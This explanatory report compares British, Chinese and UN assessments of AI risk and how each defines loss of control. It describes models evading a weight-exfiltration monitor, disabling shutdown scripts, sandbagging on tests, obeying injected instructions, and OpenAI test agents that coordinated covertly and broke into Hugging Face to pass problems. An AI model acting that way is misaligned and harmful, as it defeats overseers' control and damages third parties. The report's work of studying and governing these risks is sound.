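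In an annex, the UK government said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely, because an AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and stop anyone from switching it off.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered a much shorter period and excluded military risks, such as those from battlefield drones. It defined a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". A criminal who uses a chatbot to help attack a hospital is therefore a threat, while an AI agent that deletes the hospital's records by mistake is only a risk. An agent that deceives its operators is hard to classify, because people disagree about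 whether a model can have intent.

*Emerging processes* also suggested how companies could write their own risk thresholds. A company would first choose an outcome to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of fraud. It would then describe the test results that would cross the threshold, specifically enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The company would also set a lower threshold as a buffer and consult outsiders, including governments, because other people bear much of the risk. The UK government conceded that tests were too immature to catch every danger reliably. It offered the document as a point of reference, and companies were not required to follow it.

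### What the AI Security Institute tests

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to give officials their own technical understanding of advanced AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test models before and after release. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* divides the risks into six domains:

- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to attack computer systems
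- **Dual-use science:** misuse of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks
- **Criminal misuse:** AI help with other crimes
- **Autonomous systems:** misuse that escalates out of control, or AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight
- **Societal resilience:** effects of widespread use on the economy and society
- **Human influence:** AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people

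The first three correspond to misuse in the 2023 papers and the fourth to loss of control. Human influence could belong under misuse or societal harms. Weaponised robots have no domain of their own. The Institute keeps the details of its dual-use science work out of the agenda.

For the criminal misuse tests, researchers wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting auditors, and reworded them to make a large set. They put the requests to several models, and a language model graded each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. Many substantial answers would suggest that a model complies too readily, but would not show that it helps a criminal more than a web search does. The Institute acknowledges that the tests measure only compliance, in text, on a single attempt. It plans studies that compare people using AI with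 people using internet search, which would measure uplift more directly.

The Institute had built more than 80 automated tests for cyber misuse, but it found that quick tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. It therefore also asks teams of cyber and AI specialists to get as much as they can out of a model. This better imitates a skilled attacker, though the result depends partly on the specialists.

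Loss of control needs a different approach because there are few past cases to copy. The Institute borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Researchers then break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and test each separately. Their benchmark for self-replication, a system's ability to copy itself across the internet, has 50 tasks. In one, a model has to complete a legitimate job and secretly copy out a model's weights while a second language model tries to detect the copying.

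A model that succeeds can evade that particular monitor in a mock environment, but researchers would still need to find out whether it would try without instructions and whether better monitoring would stop it. The Institute therefore also studies propensity, including whether models tend to take severely misaligned actions such as trying to escape human control permanently.

Rough gives no reason for the 2025 change of name, but the agenda makes the new emphasis fairly clear. The government had used "AI safety" to mean preventing harm of any kind, accidental or deliberate, whereas "security" puts more weight on attackers and threats to the state. The Institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and it develops its crime scenarios with the Home Office and the police. The agenda has no domain for discrimination or privacy. The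 Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with important steps on national security, but finds that people harmed in these ways may have no redress. The Institute kept autonomous systems and societal effects in its programme after the change of name, so its work is not limited to crime.

### Official wordings of loss of control

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the science department defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied on 5 March that AI models might behave in unintended or unforeseen ways and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He described the Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. He did not define loss of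 control or say whether departments shared a definition.

Seven months later, Narayan was AI minister and the government had a short description of loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The House of Lords Library quotes a similar warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

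The word "evade" in the Cabinet Office's description excludes some harmful incidents and includes some harmless ones. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its records unsupervised, and the agent deletes them while following its instructions. The Cabinet Office's description excludes this case because the agent evaded nothing, but the Institute's category of harmful action without meaningful oversight would include it. Now suppose an agent slips past its monitor for an hour but does no damage, and staff easily regain control. The Cabinet Office's description includes this case. The Institute's category would exclude it because the agent did no harm, and the *International AI Safety Report* would exclude it because control was easy to regain.

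On 29 November the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that, unless something changes, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. Burnham read the sentence to a parliamentary committee the next day, including its statement that the directors "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This danger is broader than a system escaping, because the gap between AI and the methods for controlling it could widen for years before any system did.

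Burnham's principles come closest to describing what control would require. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes four international guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An unsupervised agent would not meet this standard, even if it never tried to hide.

| Source | What the wording covers | What it leaves out |
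|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research agenda | Misuse that escalates; harmful action without meaningful oversight | Harmless escapes |
| Narayan, March 2026 | Unintended behaviour as a possible cause | What loss of control is |
| Cabinet Office, October 2026 | Autonomous systems that evade oversight, with or without harm | Systems nobody supervised; whether people can regain control |
| de Zoete and Burnikell, the sentence Burnham read out | Capabilities outpacing oversight and control | A particular event, a probability or a date |
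| Prime Minister's Office, November 2026 | Whether AI does what people want, and whether they can detect failures and step in | How serious a failure has to be |

The differences matter in practice because the government is considering new reporting rules. In October the Cabinet Office said it would look at how companies or operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A rule based on "evade human oversight" could require companies to report a harmless escape that they need not report under California's law. It could also miss the hospital's deleted records unless the drafters added a separate category for accidents.

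### The National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event, and independent experts review the work. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that departments then assess the scenario's impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years.

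The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, sets out the scores. Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Impact also has five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and takes account of seven kinds of effect. "Catastrophic" is therefore the top score for a national emergency and does not measure harm to civilisation as a whole.

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as a long-term issue, according to Tech Monitor. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) made no commitment in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*. He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's separate AI risk register included such scenarios, but he did not describe them or give their scores.

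The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reported that it added seven risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats, and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists attacks on water systems, digital infrastructure and police systems, and a mass IT outage. None of the additions named in these two articles concerns loss of control. The same day, the Cabinet Office discussed AI among longer-term challenges, with examples such as jobs, deepfakes and trust in institutions. Loss of control therefore appears to have no scored entry of its own, although ministers now treat it as a national risk.

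The UK government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including the use and capability of artificial intelligence. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 register that chronic risks gradually erode the economy, the community or national security, and that leaving them out made the register more useful to emergency planners.

This approach is sensible for the slow effects of AI on jobs but poorly suited to a runaway agent. The Cabinet Office warned in October 2026 that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. Some existing plans would still help, since a hospital needs backups whether a criminal or an AI agent has disabled its computers. But stopping an agent, unlike finding a criminal, may require several companies to shut down machines in different countries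 at once. Covid-19 showed the danger of preparing for the wrong version of a risk, because the register's pandemic scenario had assumed influenza.

Loss of control would still be difficult to score. The lowest estimate Gladstone collected from AI company staff was a 4% annual chance of an incident with global and irreversible effects, which comes to about 18% over five years, in the second-highest band. The highest was 20% a year, which comes to about 67% over five years, in the top band. A sceptic who put the annual chance at one in 10,000 would get a five-year figure of 0.05%, in the lowest band. With so little evidence to choose between these figures, the score would depend heavily on whom the department consulted. A worst-case scenario without a likelihood score would avoid that problem and still give emergency planners something to rehearse.

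### The missing thresholds

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", although the government had advised companies to set risk thresholds three years earlier. Others include the lack of any legal power to inspect models, require incident reports or halt a release.

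The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide, with scientific advice, which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. The AI Security Institute can't take on this role because it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. On the day of the Cabinet Office announcement, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though its work might later inform formal standards.

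As a remedy, the committee proposes combining five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, enforceable digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The duty to prevent harm would make the missing definitions more urgent, because a court could not easily judge whether a developer had done enough without knowing how much risk the law allows. But fixed numbers could quickly become outdated, and the committee accepts that regulation has to become more flexible.

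Other MPs had already questioned the voluntary system. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*) to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The government normally has two months to answer a committee report, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. Burnham's statement of 30 November dealt with some of the same gaps, though it was not the government's reply. He called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how developers manage risk. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that the Institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. He did not say what level of risk would be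 unacceptable.

### How far the tests support the warnings

The Institute's tests support some claims in the directors' letter better than others. The easiest to support with tests is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", because a monitor has a limitation if a model gets past it in a fair trial. The agenda describes how the Institute runs such trials but gives few results for autonomous systems, so it is better evidence of what the Institute can measure than of how dangerous current models are.

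The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is hard to dispute, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, but it does not establish that the techniques will fail.

The warning that capabilities could outrun control is a forecast that combines test results with judgements about how fast AI and safety research will advance. The directors based part of it on AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which they said had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". The Institute's replication tests don't measure this use of AI, and "a lot closer" doesn't specify how far away such self-improvement still is.

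Burnham's published statement was firmer than the directors' sentence. He said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and did not repeat their uncertainty in that passage. He also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had helped attackers take services at the work and pensions ministry offline. These claims concern reported attacks, and laboratory tests can't confirm them. His office was more cautious about the ministry, saying that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools and that investigations were continuing.

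The government's decision to prepare for incidents requires less evidence than its forecasts do. Emergency planners routinely prepare for events they consider unlikely, and the summer's break-ins had already shown that agents could get out of test environments. Companies were running those agents internally, where the Institute has no legal right of access. The Institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, so its tests could miss the most dangerous models unless their developers chose to share them.

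## Chinese assessments: official standards and the World Internet Conference report

Unlike Britain, China keeps its official list of AI risks in one document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Two less authoritative documents cover many of the same risks: a risk management framework from a Shanghai laboratory, and a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

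### Who stands behind each document

The official framework comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) began an annual series. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to the Chinese government.

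In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the framework as guidance that regulators can use as a ruler for measuring companies. It is not law, and China has separate rules for generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content and human-like chatbots.

The second document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, and they published version 2.0 on 19 July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a later document from Concordia and the developer Z.AI, describes Concordia as an "independent social enterprise".

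The conference report has the least official standing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) states that its conclusions "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". Qiao and Zeng work at Beijing institutions and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The contributors include staff of Huawei, Alibaba, the state media company People.cn, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The report is therefore good evidence of what this mixed group could agree to publish, but not of government policy.

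| Risk | Official framework | Shanghai framework | Conference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Application risks | Misuse | Split between misuse and catastrophic risks |
| Manipulation of opinion | Spread over several headings | A risk area with its own thresholds | Information integrity; dependence on chatbots comes under social risks |
| Loss of control | Spread over all three classes | A category of its own | Catastrophic risks |

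### Three classes in the official framework

TC260 sorts risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities. Application risks come from people using AI wrongly, excessively or maliciously, and from products built on AI. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics. For an AI tutor, inventing a historical date would be an inherent risk, a fraudster using it to write scam messages would be an application risk, and many pupils ceasing to think for themselves would be a derivative risk.

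Help with weapons falls under application risks because it is a form of malicious use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes Version 2.0's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" and calls the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training data includes such knowledge. The framework warned that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. That would reduce what the model knows, but it would not stop the model from looking up the same material.

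Version 3.0 gives robots and other machines with AI a separate heading under application risks. Most of the dangers listed there are accidents, such as a robot injuring someone because it misread its surroundings, or a fault spreading through a group of unmanned vehicles. The heading also covers emotional dependence on companion robots and manipulation by them.

Some of the inherent risks TC260 lists are political, such as "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Gladstone's survey for the US State Department, by contrast, listed the use of AI to get round export controls as a form of weaponisation.

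The framework grades risks by criteria that include where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. These criteria suit a chatbot with 100 million users but may work less well for an experimental agent, because a company can run a very dangerous system internally with only a few dozen users.

### The wording on loss of control

TC260 writes that AI "may even" bring derivative risks such as "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制). The word "even" marks this as the most remote possibility in the sentence, which also covers AI's effects on social structures, ecology, culture and ethics. TC260 is less tentative elsewhere. It writes in the preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. One of its five governing principles is to ensure that AI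 always remains under human control.

Behaviour that could lead to an escape appears under inherent risks. To complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This is close to what other assessments call power-seeking. A box in the text cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test. It also cites reports of models that broke out of isolation to improve their scores and entered real systems outside.

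A third passage, under application risks, covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. According to the framework, severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning.

The framework organises its technical countermeasures by the same three classes, so a developer who read only the part on derivative risks would miss the remedies for a model that resists shutdown. The EU Code also separates causes from outcomes, but it lists such behaviour as a possible source of loss of control, so a company can follow the connection more easily.

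The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is also broader than the English one. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that a machine no longer runs according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. A chatbot that rambles could be out of control in the first sense even if its operator can still switch it off. Version 2.0's phrase about weapons uses "loss of control" to mean knowledge reaching the wrong people. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in a translation will therefore overstate how often the text expresses concern about runaway AI.

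### Yellow lines, red lines and persuasion

The Shanghai framework sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and sets two thresholds for the dangers it tests for. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the framework treats as intolerable. A company may deploy a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

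In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied these lines to frontier models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, or the yellow lines for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at persuading people.

That result shows that the models can persuade, not that they have caused harm. Most models may have crossed the early-warning line because they really are that persuasive, or because the line is low. Read strictly, the finding means that most frontier models should be deployed only under controls, though the framework is voluntary and nobody can require this. When Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's tests in February, they cut the areas from seven to five but still kept persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its own list.

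The reassuring results from 2025 are now old. Concordia launched a new version of a separate platform for monitoring frontier model risks on the day version 2.0 of the framework came out. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Five areas, rated in words

Qiao and colleagues sort risks by their main impact and exclude military uses. They define catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and "potentially threatening humanity's long-term survival and development". The definition includes loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so an incident that killed 51 people, which would count as a catastrophe under California's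 SB 53, would probably not qualify unless it threatened to spread.

These assessments rate evidence and severity separately for each area, using a few words rather than numerical scores. They do not rate likelihood.

| Area | Example | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Cloned voices of senior US officials used to win people's trust | Strong for cyberattacks and fraud; many incidents | Substantial harm already |
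| Information integrity | A fake video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | False content still spreading; detection unreliable | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | Banks that depend on the same few AI suppliers | More high-risk uses; rising risk of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm, possibly significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Pupils who did worse in exams after losing an AI tutor | Effects on jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited harm so far, but it accumulates |
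| Catastrophic and existential | Models that crossed the boundaries of test environments | Mostly capability tests and expert judgement | Some harm emerging; potentially severe |

The first three areas have therefore already caused real harm "to a considerable extent", while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly has the best evidence for the smaller harms. But Qiao and colleagues cite that report repeatedly, including for what models can do in cyberattacks, so the two reports' findings are not fully independent.

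Weapons fall under two areas, since misuse includes "access to dangerous knowledge" and catastrophic risks include the spread of dangerous capabilities. In discussing the evidence, Qiao and colleagues group AI-assisted pathogen design with the risks that have not yet appeared in frequent incidents. The strong rating for misuse rests on fraud and cyberattacks, so it should not be read as covering biological weapons.

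Some examples are weaker than they look. Employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs, about 94%, were in industries highly exposed to AI. But the central bank's study could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring. The education example is stronger because it comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Students with an AI tutor that gave direct answers did better in practice work, but once the researchers took the tutor away, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never had one.

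### What the incident counts measure

The main numbers behind the ratings come from an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. It has about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to about 383 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026.

These are counts of media coverage. Software collects and classifies the stories, and the totals can change when journalists become more interested in AI or when the OECD changes its method. The counts also include hazards, so not every record involves harm. Qiao and colleagues warn in a note that growth in records is not the same as growth in actual incidents, but in their severity rating for misuse they write that incident numbers "continue to rise rapidly". The individual cases of fraud and fake video are solid evidence of harm, but the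 rise in records shows little about how fast that harm is growing.

Improving the incident counts would require better reporting. Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries, including China, had prepared for frontier AI risks. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Priorities without probabilities

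To decide what to deal with first, Qiao and colleagues use urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on reach, duration and whether the harm can be undone. Both are qualitative, and the combinations lead to four kinds of response:

- **Urgent but localised:** contain it quickly. A wave of voice-cloning scams would fit here.
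- **Widespread but gradual:** monitor it for years and adjust. Pupils' dependence on AI tutors is an obvious case.
- **Urgent, widespread and hard to reverse:** test before deployment, and keep the means to take over or shut down. An agent capable of disabling several countries' power grids would belong here.
- **Neither urgent nor widespread:** rely on routine quality checks, as with a shop's chatbot that gets the opening hours wrong.

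This scheme also leaves out likelihood. The conference report therefore avoids the scoring problem that loss of control poses for Britain's risk register, because an event that has never happened can still be urgent if there would be little time to stop it. But a government can't use the report to decide how much to spend on one unlikely catastrophe rather than another. The areas don't have fixed positions either, so two readers could put the same risk in different places.

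The strongest recommendation concerns artificial superintelligence, which Qiao and colleagues define as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important fields. They say there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that people could control it, and they recommend that work on capabilities that could lead to it be "approached cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established".

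### Do the documents converge with Western ones?

Chinese assessments arguably cover many of the same catastrophic risks as the EU Code. TC260's box on shutdown and deception describes behaviour that would fit easily into the Code's list of sources of loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory tests for cyber offence and manipulation, two of the Code's four mandatory risks, and its work on uncontrolled AI research covers part of a third. China's regulator has also raised the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology, according to a September 2026 issue of AI Safety in China.

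Scientists from China and the West have gone further in joint statements. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London. They warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The signatories did not speak for their governments.

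Other evidence for convergence is weaker. A speaker quoted by China Daily said that version 2.0 was "further aligning with international norms", but China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in printing that. Many of the same people and sources also appear on both sides. For example, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who co-wrote Touzet and colleagues' risk modelling paper, contributed to the conference report. Shared vocabulary can come from shared authors, and it doesn't show that China and the EU would agree on when to stop a release.

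### How far information control shapes the categories

The other reading is that these documents extend the Chinese state's existing control of information to AI. The best evidence is TC260's list of inherent risks, which includes "illegal information" (违法信息) as a possible result of hidden malicious instructions or unsuitable training data. China's rules on generative AI forbid content that incites subversion of state power, along with terrorist propaganda and pornography. Tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent and tricking it into criticising the Communist Party could therefore count as the same kind of safety failure.

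Other passages also reflect concern for social stability. Version 2.0 warned that AI was changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education and challenging the "traditional social order", in the Carnegie Endowment's translation. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary of the first version, lists "cognitive warfare" among application risks. Version 3.0 promotes tools for identifying content and tracing its origin, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). These tools can expose deepfakes, but they can also help the authorities trace ordinary posts, such as jokes, to the people who posted them.

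The conference report supports this reading less clearly. It gives information integrity its own heading, but the concern is not unique to China, since the EU requires companies to assess harmful manipulation and the *International AI Safety Report* also covers it. The conference report's examples are more revealing. The fake candidate was Irish, the impersonated officials were American, and none of the cases illustrating the five areas is identified as Chinese. The definition of information integrity also doesn't mention governments that mislead their own citizens.

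Information control explains only part of these documents. A model that disables its own shutdown script threatens its operator whatever it says about politics, and the passages on such behaviour have grown as agents have become more capable. The two readings mostly describe different parts of the text, but both apply to the tests of safeguards, where a high refusal rate could mean that a model withholds weapons recipes, political criticism or both. A foreign regulator would need to know which forbidden questions the testers asked the model before relying on a Chinese safety test.

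## The UN scientific panel and the AI agent incidents of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities and risks for all member states. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. In September it added a brief on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier official assessments had relied mostly on laboratory tests and theory to discuss loss of control, but the panel could draw on a real break-in.

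### Forty experts and a civilian mandate

The UN General Assembly appoints the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The UN neither reviews nor approves their findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the UN voted in February to adopt the panel. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

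Two of the UN panel's 40 members are from China and two are from the United States. The American members do not represent the US government, which no longer has a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should help policymakers without telling them what to do. The founding resolution limits the panel's work to "the non-military domain". The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the official page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

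### Where the dangers sit among seven domains

In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorts its findings by subject, not by cause or by size of harm. The seven domains are:

- the state of AI science and where it is heading
- uses in research, healthcare, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
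- culture, personal flourishing, autonomy and children's safety
- how reliable AI is and how to manage and govern it

The panel places loss of control in the domain of security, systems and the environment, which also covers cyberattacks, energy use and electronic waste. It treats loss of control as an alignment risk, along with bias, deception and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

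The panel classifies manipulation under several domains. It places political persuasion and deepfakes under human rights, information and democracy, and dependence on companion chatbots under culture and autonomy. It wants governments to look beyond individual messages to the design of the systems that target and amplify them.

The report omits military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, including drone swarms, because of the panel's mandate. It mentions chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, but lists the subject as a gap in the evidence. The panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

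The panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars. Its report identifies the dangers the members consider pressing but doesn't rank them by severity.

### What science cannot guarantee

The most quoted finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In the press release for the report, the panel also quotes Bengio's much broader statement that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

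The evidence for the narrower finding, that agents don't always follow instructions, is good, because a few clear violations are enough to show it. The panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reports that attackers who planted hidden instructions in documentation or code could make popular coding agents obey them instead of the user and carry out harmful commands, with success rates as high as 84%.

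Bengio's broader statement that AI's safety can't be guaranteed is also true, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Aviation can't guarantee safety either, though unlike AI it has measured failure rates. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to develop such measurements for AI.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio criticises the report for a different omission, objecting that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. That definition is hard to reconcile with the panel's own finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The same complaint came up again when the panel addressed the Hugging Face breach, which happened less than two weeks after the preliminary report came out.

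### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training in May. Agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the service failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not realise what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' improvised message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made a new one.

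Agents that were stuck on their test problems then began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

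In August, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The known harm was limited. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face later found the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to the cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software. OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

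*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of news reports, classifies the breach as an incident with actual harm, not a hazard. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The label is still reasonable, because the agents entered another company's systems and took data. On the five-grade scale of evidence, the breach is an incident without serious harm.

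### Testing the breach against three conditions

In its brief, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This is close to the EU Code's wording and broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio leads both the panel and the report, so readers could easily assume the term means the same in both.

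The panel names three conditions for losing control: an agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so. These closely resemble the propensity, capabilities and opportunity described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio said all three came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in fact taking an internal test, but the systems they broke into were real.

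OpenAI wanted agents to solve the test problems by exploiting the software provided. Many agents instead pursued a misaligned goal, which was to get a passing score by any route they could find. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to finding a solution. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered credentials and access that might help the group.

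Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue against calling this misalignment. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they say the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules. OpenAI's figures partly support this argument. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

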